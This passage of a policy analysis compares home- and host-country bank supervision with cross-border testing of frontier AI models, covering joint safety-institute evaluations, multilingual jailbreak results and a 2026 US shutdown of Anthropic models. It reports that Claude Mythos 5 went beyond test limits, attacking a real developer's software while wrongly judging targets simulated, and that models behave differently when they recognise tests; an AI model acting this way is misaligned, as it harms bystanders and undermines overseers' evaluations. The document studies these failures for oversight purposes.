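Even a home country that tests may stop too early. Suppose a second round of tests would cost 2 and prevent 3 in damage worldwide. The world would gain 1, but a home country that bears 45% of the damage would save only 1.35, so it would skip the second round. It would need to bear more than two-thirds of the damage to gain from the extra tests. A host country could therefore see real evaluation results and still get less testing than it would have paid for.

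### Resources, infrastructure and exposure

In the example, countries differ only in their share of the damage. Herring (2007), in *Conflicts Between Home and Host Country Prudential Supervisors*, identified three asymmetries between home and host supervisors, in resources, infrastructure and exposure.

Supervisors in most countries that use frontier models lack the money, staff and expertise to repeat an American evaluation, or even to judge whether it was done well. However, a rich home country does not always fund its evaluator well. The American civilian centre has a far smaller budget than the British institute, so Britain may be better equipped than the United States to run unclassified tests.

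In banking, infrastructure means the accounting rules, auditors and courts that supervisors depend on. Even a supervisor with excellent staff cannot judge a bank whose accounts are unreliable. For AI, the equivalents would include incident reporting, independent auditors and agreed test methods, all of which are immature even in home countries. The American government learned of an Anthropic model's visa applications only when Anthropic told it.

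Weak infrastructure in a host country also affects what the home country tests. If nobody in Kenya records how often criminals use AI models for fraud, American testers may never learn that the problem exists. They would miss the harm even if they cared as much about Kenyans as about Americans.

Exposure is how much a bank's foreign business matters to the home and host countries. The Chicago Fed's *Global Banking and National Regulation* (2007) reports that many presenters at a 2006 conference noted that a foreign office can be large for the host but small for the parent bank and its home supervisor. Bruegel's *Cooperation between home and host countries* (2012) adds that the home supervisor is then reluctant to share information. In an Oxford working paper, Iaydjiev writes that hosts whose banks are mostly foreign-owned also have little control over their own financial systems and little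 say in the international rules.

Suppose Kenyan hospitals rely on an American model to decide which patients need urgent care. A fault that appeared only in Kiswahili could be a national emergency in Kenya, but the developer would earn little of its revenue there, and few American voters would hear about the fault. Of Herring's three asymmetries, this one probably matters most for AI, because money and better infrastructure would not give the home country a reason to look for the fault.

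Small host countries can also be left out of supervisory colleges, which are meant to help them. Beck notes that home supervisors mainly invite the hosts that matter to the bank, which may exclude a country where the bank dominates the local market. An AI college that invited only a developer's biggest markets would have the same gap.

Hosts can also use exposure to decide where to use their few testers. Paul Wright, of Britain's Financial Services Authority, told the 2006 conference that a host could be comfortable relying on the home supervisor when a firm had relatively little impact in the host country, and that the two supervisors should work together more closely when the impact was high. By that standard, Kenya could accept American results for a model that few Kenyans use and save its effort for the one used in its hospitals.

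### When supervisors stepped in during the financial crisis

Beck, Todorov and Wagner looked for this bias in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They began with a mathematical model of a supervisor deciding whether to close a weak bank. Closing it now returns its investment of 1. If the bank stays open, it recovers with probability *λ* and its investment pays *R*. Otherwise depositors and owners lose everything, and the wider economy loses a further *c*. A supervisor who counted everyone's gains and losses would close the bank whenever *λ* was below (1 + *c*)/(*R* + *c*).

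A national bank supervisor ignores foreigners' gains and losses, and the effect depends on who the foreigners are. A bank's owners gain most from keeping it open, since they take the profit if it recovers, while depositors and the firms that borrow from it bear much of the loss if it fails. The supervisor therefore intervenes too late when depositors or borrowers are foreign, because it ignores part of the loss, and too soon when owners are foreign, because it ignores part of the profit. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example.

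| Type of bank | Chance of failure at which the supervisor steps in |
|---|---|
| Entirely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half its deposits are foreign | 7.5% |
| Half its assets are foreign | 6.4% |
| Half its shares are foreign-owned | 2.8% |

If the foreign share is the same for deposits, assets and ownership, the threshold returns to 5.4%, however international the bank is, because the supervisor then counts the same fraction of the gains as of the losses. Similarly, in the example of the eleven countries, the home country refuses to test because it pays the whole cost and gets 30% of the benefit. If it paid only 30% of the cost, or 0.6, it would test.

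Beck and colleagues then studied 55 banks in Western Europe and the United States that failed or needed government help. They measured each bank's distress by what insurance against its default cost three days before the authorities acted. A high price suggests the supervisor had waited a long time.

The results fit the theory. Each extra percentage point of foreign ownership was associated with an insurance price about 0.8% to 1% lower, and each extra point of foreign deposits or assets with a price about 0.8% to 1.3% higher. On a typical estimate, supervisors let a bank with 30 points more foreign deposits and assets become about a third more expensive to insure before they acted. The three big Icelandic banks, which had many foreign depositors and almost entirely Icelandic owners, were among the four banks with the highest prices.

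The evidence is moderately strong. The simple correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the pattern became clear only after Beck and colleagues controlled for factors such as the bank's size, state ownership and whether Lehman Brothers had already failed. The pattern held when they checked whether markets had expected the intervention and accounted for differences from banks that needed no help. But 55 banks is a small sample, and 15 of the interventions came in October 2008, when governments were putting capital into many large banks at once. The timing of those 15 may reflect the general panic more than decisions about individual banks.

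A frontier developer with mostly American shareholders and mostly foreign users has the mix that made bank supervisors lenient. The United States would receive most of the profit and bear only part of the harm. The comparison is imperfect because the study measures how long supervisors waited to act on a bank they could see was weak, whereas an evaluation body must first decide how hard to look for a problem.

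The theory also gives a reason to distrust host countries. When a foreign bank owns a local subsidiary, the host country bears the local risks but receives few of the profits, so Beck and colleagues expect its supervisor to be too strict. A country with no frontier developer might similarly demand more tests and longer delays than the risk justifies, although its own people would go without the model while they waited.

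### Icesave

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, launched a high-interest online savings account called Icesave in Britain in October 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. Within two years of the British launch, about 300,000 people in Britain had deposited around £4.5 billion. About 125,000 people in the Netherlands had deposited about €1.7 billion. Iceland's population was only about 320,000.

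Landsbanki took these deposits through branches. European rules let a bank licensed in one member country open branches in the others. These rules applied to Iceland although it was outside the EU. Iceland's supervisor was therefore responsible for the bank's solvency, and Iceland's guarantee fund covered the first €20,887 of each saver's deposits. The supervisor had a few dozen staff to watch three banks whose combined assets were close to ten times Iceland's annual output.

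Beck and colleagues think the Icelandic supervisors acted late partly because their incentives were distorted and partly because they lacked strength and competence. The host supervisors had little information about the branches and even less power to intervene. In 2008 the British supervisor pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, but the bank failed before doing so. A local-incorporation rule would have required a subsidiary from the start.

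On 7 October 2008 the Icelandic authorities took control of Landsbanki. They moved Icelanders' deposits to a new state-owned bank and left the Icesave accounts in the old one. On 8 October Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under an anti-terrorism law. Britain then repaid its savers in full, and the Netherlands repaid Dutch savers up to €100,000 each.

The two governments asked Iceland to reimburse the guaranteed minimum, nearly €4 billion, or about €12,000 per Icelander. Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 the court that applies European market rules to Iceland held that the state had not broken those rules by failing to ensure payment. Money from the sale of Landsbanki's assets did not fully cover the depositors' claims until 2016.

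Better incentives alone would not have solved Iceland's problem. VoxEU notes that a national supervisor may lack the resources to deal with a bank that is large relative to the country's economy, and a Federal Reserve (2015) speech warned host countries that a home country may lack "the resources or the will" to rescue a failing bank or close it in an orderly way. The United States is in a much stronger position than Iceland was. But a frontier developer could set up in a small country that has cheap electricity and few testers, and that country could neither examine the model properly nor compensate anyone the model harmed.

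Britain's position in 2008 was closer to that of most countries using AI today. Hundreds of thousands of British residents depended on a foreign company they reached through a website, and the British supervisor had little power over it.

### Reasons a home country might test anyway

A home country has a much stronger reason to test for a catastrophe than for the moderate damage in the example. If the damage were 10,000 instead of 100, the same evaluation would save 500, and a country that bore only 1% of the damage would still save 5 by spending 2. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so it would have ample reason to test for the risk of a pandemic that struck every country equally. The incentive is weakest for moderate harms that fall mostly abroad, such as fraud in Kenya or false election information in South Korea.

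Severe harm may also reach the home country first. A developer runs a new model on its own computers before anyone abroad can use it, so if the model escaped control, the harm would probably start nearby. The visa applications and the false homicide tip from another Anthropic model both went to American authorities. These are good reasons to expect that the United States will want to test for loss of control. But public descriptions of its testing do not include that risk, so a country may not run a test even when it has a strong interest in doing so.

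Reputation gives the home country another reason to care about harm to foreigners. If an American model caused a disaster in Germany, other countries might buy fewer American models. In the example, the home country would decide to test if the damage would also cost it more than 10 in lost sales. Reputation works only if people can trace the damage to the model, which is hard when criminals use it secretly, and can switch to another supplier, which is hard when most frontier models come from one country.

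Bank supervisors have been willing to upset foreigners. The closure of Herstatt shocked banks abroad, but Germany's central bank vigorously defended its role in the closure (Herring, 2017, *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*). The central bank made clear that it was concerned with conditions in Germany, not the rest of the world.

Home-country evaluation also looks less reliable for AI models because an AI evaluator's government has less to lose than a bank supervisor's. When a bank fails, its home government often has to pay for a rescue or for insured deposits, so its supervisors have a financial reason to watch the whole bank, including the foreign business. No government has a similar duty to pay the victims of an AI model. Even with public money at stake, supervisors in the financial crisis seem to have waited longer to act when more of the depositors were foreign.

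A home supervisor may also put off closing a bank if its country would then have to repay depositors in foreign branches, according to theoretical work that Beck summarises. A government that stops a dangerous model does not have to make such payments, though it may give up tax revenue or a lead over a rival country.

Governments could bring the home country's incentives closer to the world's by making developers pay for harm abroad. Suppose foreign victims in the example could sue the developer in its home country and recover 20 of their 70 in damage. If the developer's owners all lived there, the home country would then bear half the total damage and save 2.5 by testing, enough to justify the cost. But the home country's legislature would first have to give foreigners that right, at the expense of its own companies.

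## Whether a second evaluation finds what the first missed

A home country with every reason to test thoroughly could still miss faults. Relying on its tests alone is risky if a second competent evaluator often finds faults that the first missed, but tests by host countries mostly waste the developer's time if the results would nearly always be the same. Governments have published some evidence on this since late 2024, although much of it concerns models that are now old.

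### The joint American and British tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and shared their findings with the developers before the models' release. Each institute ran its own tests in a limited time. They compared each model with several already on the market. The table gives the hacking results from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from their joint report on o1 (2024).

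| Model | American test: tasks solved | British test: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 46% (best comparison model: 46%) |

The Americans used 40 public challenges. The British used 47, including 32 they had developed privately, and their figures here are for tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". An official who saw only the American results would have worried more about o1, which was well ahead of its rivals in those tests, while one who saw only the British results would have worried more about Sonnet.

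The disagreement is weaker than it looks. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. Even o1's ten-point lead came from only four challenges. The British results also changed between the two reports. The best apprentice-level score among the same four models, Sonnet and its three comparison models, rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second, perhaps because the institute had changed its prompts or scoring.

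The institutes agreed on other subjects. Both found that Sonnet was better than its rivals at software development, and both got past its safeguards without much trouble. In biology, the American institute found that Sonnet did much worse than human experts on most question sets. When given specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British institute did not publish its biology results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two agreed on biology, one of the most dangerous subjects.

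The joint tests show that a government learns more about a model from two sets of tasks than from one. Because the institutes mostly used different tasks, the tests cannot show how often two teams would get the same result from the same test.

### Safeguard tests in 2025

The institutes' work on safeguards the following year, which OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025, is better evidence that outside testers find faults. The American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute worked on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given it unusually deep access, including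 to safeguards that were not yet public.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its safeguards to attack. One universal jailbreak they found led the company to redesign the safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Anthropic also concluded that testers find more complex faults when they can keep working on a system than when they test it only once.

In these cases, outside testers found serious faults that the developers had missed. But the accounts come from the developers, who chose what to disclose. The two institutes also worked on different problems at OpenAI, so the British reports do not show that the American testers had missed anything. The cases are therefore strong evidence for having at least one evaluator outside the company, but weaker evidence for having two governments do the same work.

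### The network's joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has come closest to a direct comparison. In its first exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The scores, in per cent, come from the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
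|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after checking | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, Singapore's team first measured an error rate of about 10%, while the American team measured under 4%. The three teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After they fixed these differences, the results nearly matched.

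The reading scores differed because the teams had deliberately written different instructions for the model. The American team spent more time on theirs and had the model reason step by step before answering, and the model scored nearly ten points higher in their test than in the British one. Neither team had made a mistake, so checking the code would not have closed this gap.

The next exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who knew each language judged, on average, 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half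 the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. Testing in any single language would have missed some of these failures.

In the same exercise, human graders disagreed with a separate AI model that graded the answers automatically on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the automatic grader accepted the answer because of the warning. So a second evaluator can find failures by having native speakers read the first evaluator's records, without running the model again. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) notes that even human reviewers working in the same language interpreted answers differently.

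The third exercise tested AI agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that the larger of two models behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller in 14% to 35%. Behaviour was slightly safer in English overall, but not for both models or every kind of risk. The two automatic graders disagreed with people even more often than before, on 15% to 41% of tasks.

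In the hacking part of UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the British, Australian and EU teams started from the same settings and changed them one at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered one model's score but barely affected the other's. The teams also found faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some of those failures may have been the testers' fault.

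These exercises show that a single score can be several points wrong, and that testers who compare their records can often find out why. They provide little evidence of how often a second evaluator would discover a serious danger, because the teams chose public tests to study methods.

### What the investigations of Claude Mythos 5 found

In July 2026 the British institute tested seven models in 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. It went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, and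 Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic and the institute investigated separately and published their findings on the same day in October. The institute recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree. The institute therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

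Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but the institute says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

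Both explanations could be partly right, but a host country deciding whether to accept a newer model needs to know how much each one contributed. If training made the difference, the model should also behave better in ordinary use, whereas if it was only being careful during a test, the result is little evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first explanation, and a government that read only the company's report might have been too reassured. The institute could not settle the question, but it made the uncertainty public. It has also had less chance to study the newer models, since Anthropic reportedly withheld one of them, Mythos 5.1, before release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

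An outside evaluation can reveal a problem even before the evaluator starts work. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting files for METR, it noticed records that the search had missed and found a fourth case in them. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

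### Why two tests of one model can disagree

Two evaluators working a month apart could disagree and both be right, because they may have tested different versions of a model. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Mythos Preview launched, the British institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

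Prompts and tools that suit one model may not suit another. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so both institutes had to adapt their set-ups to it. A team that had not noticed the problem would have underestimated the model. When testing Sonnet, the institutes used set-ups tuned particularly to Anthropic's models, which may have put the comparison models at a disadvantage.

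What an evaluation finds also depends on the testers' effort. The American institute allowed o1 ten attempts at each hacking task, and its average score was 45%. With one attempt, it would have been 35%. Both institutes expected users to find better techniques after release, because the testers had so little time.

These problems usually make a model look less capable than it is. If one competent team reports that a model can carry out an attack and another reports that it cannot, averaging the two results would be a mistake, because the first team is probably right, provided it has checked that the success was real.

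It is harder to correct for models recognising that they are being tested. During the exercise on agents, some models carried out harmful tasks while remarking that they were in a simulation, so recognising a test can make behaviour worse as well as better. Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect what it did in 43% of the records from its automated behaviour tests, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. If the British institute ran a similar test and the model recognised that one too, the two results would agree but could both be wrong.

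### Common standards for bank accounts and AI tests

Bank supervisors can compare two banks' accounts because published rules define what counts as a loan, a loss or capital. Most large banks outside the United States follow international accounting standards, American banks follow American ones, and outside auditors check the results. But the figures also depend on each bank's judgement. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers. The estimates varied so much that, at the extremes, a bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported 8% or 12%.

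AI evaluation is at a much earlier stage. In February 2026, CAISI (2026) described the network's consensus on automated testing as preliminary, and CAISI's own guidance was still a draft. The network produced its best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. Evaluation bodies don't have to follow it, and no profession of auditors checks whether they do. They could copy the Basel Committee's method fairly cheaply if they all tested the same public model once a year. Each government would then know whose scores tend to be high or low.

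If every evaluator uses the same tasks and prompts, the results will be easier to compare, but the evaluators will also miss the same faults.

### Which tests to repeat and which to share

Countries can most easily share tests with fixed questions and clear answers, such as the multiple-choice biology questions. The sample checks suggested earlier for mutual recognition would probably have revealed most of the errors in the network's mathematics test.

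A second team probably helps most with attacks on safeguards, because it brings new ideas and one success is enough to prove a weakness. The earlier division of tests between home and host had the host check only local languages when a model is served from abroad, which now looks too narrow for a host with skilled attackers. A second team also helps with tests of hacking ability if it uses its own tasks and tools. For behaviour, repeating the same test helps less than trying a different one that the model is less likely to recognise.

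A second evaluator could be a private organisation rather than a foreign government. In September more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks each frontier company to admit several independent organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. Two private evaluators in California could provide much of the benefit of a second evaluation. A host government would still add testing in its own languages, its own secret tasks and an interest in harms that the home country might neglect.

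Each additional evaluator also finds fewer new faults. Suppose each one misses 30% of serious faults, independently of the others. One evaluator would find 70 faults in 100, two would find 91, three about 97, and four about 99. Real evaluators share methods and blind spots, so the gains would be smaller, but the pattern supports two or three strong evaluations of each model over a separate one in every country that uses it.

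## Whether host countries can get access and warning in time

A second evaluator needs access to a model to find its faults, and other countries have to hear about a danger before they can act on it. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two frontier models without notice. In September it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but other governments had little visible part in the decisions that ended them.

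### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use such models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and cited national security without giving details. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

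The concern was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had used to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration blamed Anthropic for not responding seriously when Amazon raised the problem. An official also told Axios that the models had to stay restricted until American national security systems were better protected, a broader reason that RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) repeats. If that was a reason, the order served much the same purpose as the September request to hold models back from Britain.

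The Commerce Department's legal power to do this is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled export. The department had also said in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic obeyed it but argued that the government should block releases only through a clear process set out in law.

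### How access returned

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list of 26 June contained more than 100 institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). That suggests the restrictions did not concern Anthropic alone. But the Defense Department had been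 feuding with Anthropic for months over the military use of its models, so a foreign government could not easily tell how much of the June order was about safety.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious activity it found (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised American agencies expanded early access to models and safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks, but it made no such promise to any other government.

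After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic still restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first and coordinated with the government on adding foreign ones. The British institute was using the model by July, when the institute ran the cyber tests in which Mythos 5 went beyond its limits.

### How host governments responded

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against depending on a single provider for critical systems.

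Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that hospitals had been piloting the model and researchers studying it when a foreign government switched it off. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) also quotes Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for Europe, as saying that Europe could not settle for depending on technology controlled elsewhere. A European Commission spokesman was more diplomatic, saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

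None of them could restore the service. The models came back after Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached an agreement, and it is unclear whether foreign complaints made any difference.

### How the shutdown compares with Herstatt

The German authorities closed Herstatt at the end of the German banking day, when it was mid-morning in New York. The Commerce Department sent its order at the end of the American working week, when it was 10:21 p.m. in London and 6:21 on Saturday morning in Seoul. Both home authorities apparently chose the time with little thought for users abroad, who found out when the service stopped.

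The damage was easier to limit in June than in the Herstatt case. The banks that had paid Herstatt could not get their marks back. The June order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so a hospital could switch to one of those if someone was at work to do it. But companies and agencies that used Mythos 5 to find security flaws had no equally good substitute.

In other respects, the June order is a worse precedent than the German bank closure. Nobody seriously disputed Germany's power to close a German bank, and foreign banks eventually recovered more of their claims than German banks did. The American order rested on an untested reading of the law and explicitly targeted foreigners, although Americans lost access too because nationality was hard to check.

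A few hours' notice would not have been enough for foreign governments, which also needed details of the jailbreak. Fable 5 had been public for three days. If the jailbreak had been as serious as the order implied, attackers might already have used it, and defenders in Britain or South Korea would have needed to know what to look for. Anthropic published a short description of the technique that evening, but the company itself had received only verbal evidence from the government.

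### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September. Kelly notes that this was the first time the company had left the British institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials were reportedly worried about protectionism. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

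Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan.

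The American official who defended the request as a way to secure American systems first also said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the US government and the British institute had both tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Either the Americans had tested first that time too, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

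On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. That was 17 days after the request became public and 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched. The delay mattered most for Mythos 5.1, because ordinary customers could not get it. The institute could still try Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer, with the model's refusals and filters in place.

The reversal lets developers share models with Britain without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times. It doesn't require them to. The White House could repeat its request at any time, since the first one needed no new law.

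### Access in the EU and other host countries

The EU had less access than Britain. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the export controls ended that access within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presumed on 2 July that the EU would regain access. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations in September, so European authorities probably had to wait for that version too.

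The European Commission's legal powers are weakest for models that the developer or the US government considers too dangerous to release publicly. The EU AI Act covers models on the EU market, and a model that only American organisations can use is arguably not on it. So the Commission can compel a developer to give it access to a public model, but may only be able to request access to a restricted one.

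At their June summit, G7 governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. The scheme might have spared Britain and France the June cut-off. Chatham House warns that it would also increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between countries with access and those without. Countries outside the scheme, such as Kenya or Barbados, would still learn about a dangerous model from the news.

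### What bank supervisors agreed to tell each other

The Basel Committee had tried to set rules for this kind of communication. Its *Information flows between banking supervisory authorities* (1990) explains what home and host supervisors should tell each other about a bank. It supplements the 1983 Concordat and is based on a paper that had circulated since 1987.

Home authorities should tell hosts about changes in their supervision that significantly affect the bank's offices in the host countries, and answer factual questions about the bank. If they doubt a host's supervision and are considering action that would affect offices there, they should consult the host first. They should also be "ready to take host authorities into their confidence" about a particular bank, even when it is in trouble. If they act to protect depositors, they should coordinate with hosts as far as possible.

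The host should contact the home authority when it finds or suspects a serious problem at a bank, without waiting for a request. A small local problem can matter if it casts doubt on the bank's managers or internal controls, because the same weakness may exist elsewhere in the group. The host should also warn the home authority, where possible, before withdrawing the bank's licence.

Many countries had bank secrecy laws that stood in the way. The Committee pointed out that these laws did not stop supervisors from discussing general matters such as the quality of a bank's management. For information about named customers, it urged governments to change the law on four conditions:

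- The recipient uses the information only for supervision and does not pass it to other officials.
- Information can flow in both directions, though the two countries need not exchange exactly the same details.
- The law protects its confidentiality, except in criminal prosecutions.
- The recipient consults the sender, where possible, before acting on it.

The duty to warn had a large exception, because the Committee accepted that a home authority could not always reveal a bank's difficulties if disclosure would make it harder to restore confidence. The supplement was a statement of best practice and had no legal force.

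The BCCI case soon showed how little the supplement could achieve. The supplement is dated 30 April 1990, twelve days after Price Waterhouse warned the Bank of England about false transactions at BCCI. The Bank of England then withheld details of the First American loans from the Federal Reserve, although both belonged to the Committee. The supplement did not strictly apply, because it dealt with exchanges between home and host supervisors and both were hosts of BCCI. But an authority that took its purpose seriously would have answered the Federal Reserve. The supplement remains current, and Better Regulation's *Principle 13* (2024) shows that the Committee's present standard on home and host supervisors still refers to it.

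### Which warnings are possible when results are classified

Under the bank rules, the United States should have told its allies about the June order in advance, or at least explained it promptly. Some of these rules would work for frontier models even if the test results stayed secret.

| Bank rule | Equivalent for a frontier model | If the results are classified |
|---|---|---|
| Home reports measures that affect offices abroad | Home says that it will restrict a model, and when | Possible, because the notice need not give the reason |
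| Home answers factual questions | Home says which version it tested, for which risks and with what access | Mostly possible |
| Home confides in hosts about a troubled bank | Home explains the fault it found | Possible only with allies whose staff have clearance |
| Host reports serious local problems | Host reports jailbreaks and misuse | Possible unless the host classifies its own findings |
| Home and host coordinate their actions | Both restrict the model or warn users together | Partly possible, since visible action reveals that something is wrong |

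Advance notice also carries a risk, because attackers who learned that a powerful hacking model was about to be withdrawn might rush to use it. A home country could reduce the risk by telling only the other evaluation bodies, a few hours ahead. They could then have staff ready to help hospitals switch to another model, without announcing anything themselves.

A general warning can also be useful without specific details. An American official could tell South Korea that a model's safeguards against hacking had failed a test, without describing the test. South Korea could then keep the model out of its power companies until it learned more. It would have to trust the American judgement, but it would be better off than it was on 12 June.

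Classification need not delay sharing as long as bank secrecy could. Secrecy laws protected customers, so a supervisor willing to share information might have to wait for its parliament to change them. Governments classify test results to protect their own interests, and officials can start or stop sharing them quickly, without new legislation.

Secrecy was not the main problem in June. The evidence came from a private company's researchers, and Anthropic was able to discuss it publicly. The Commerce Department could have told other governments about the order without revealing any classified results.

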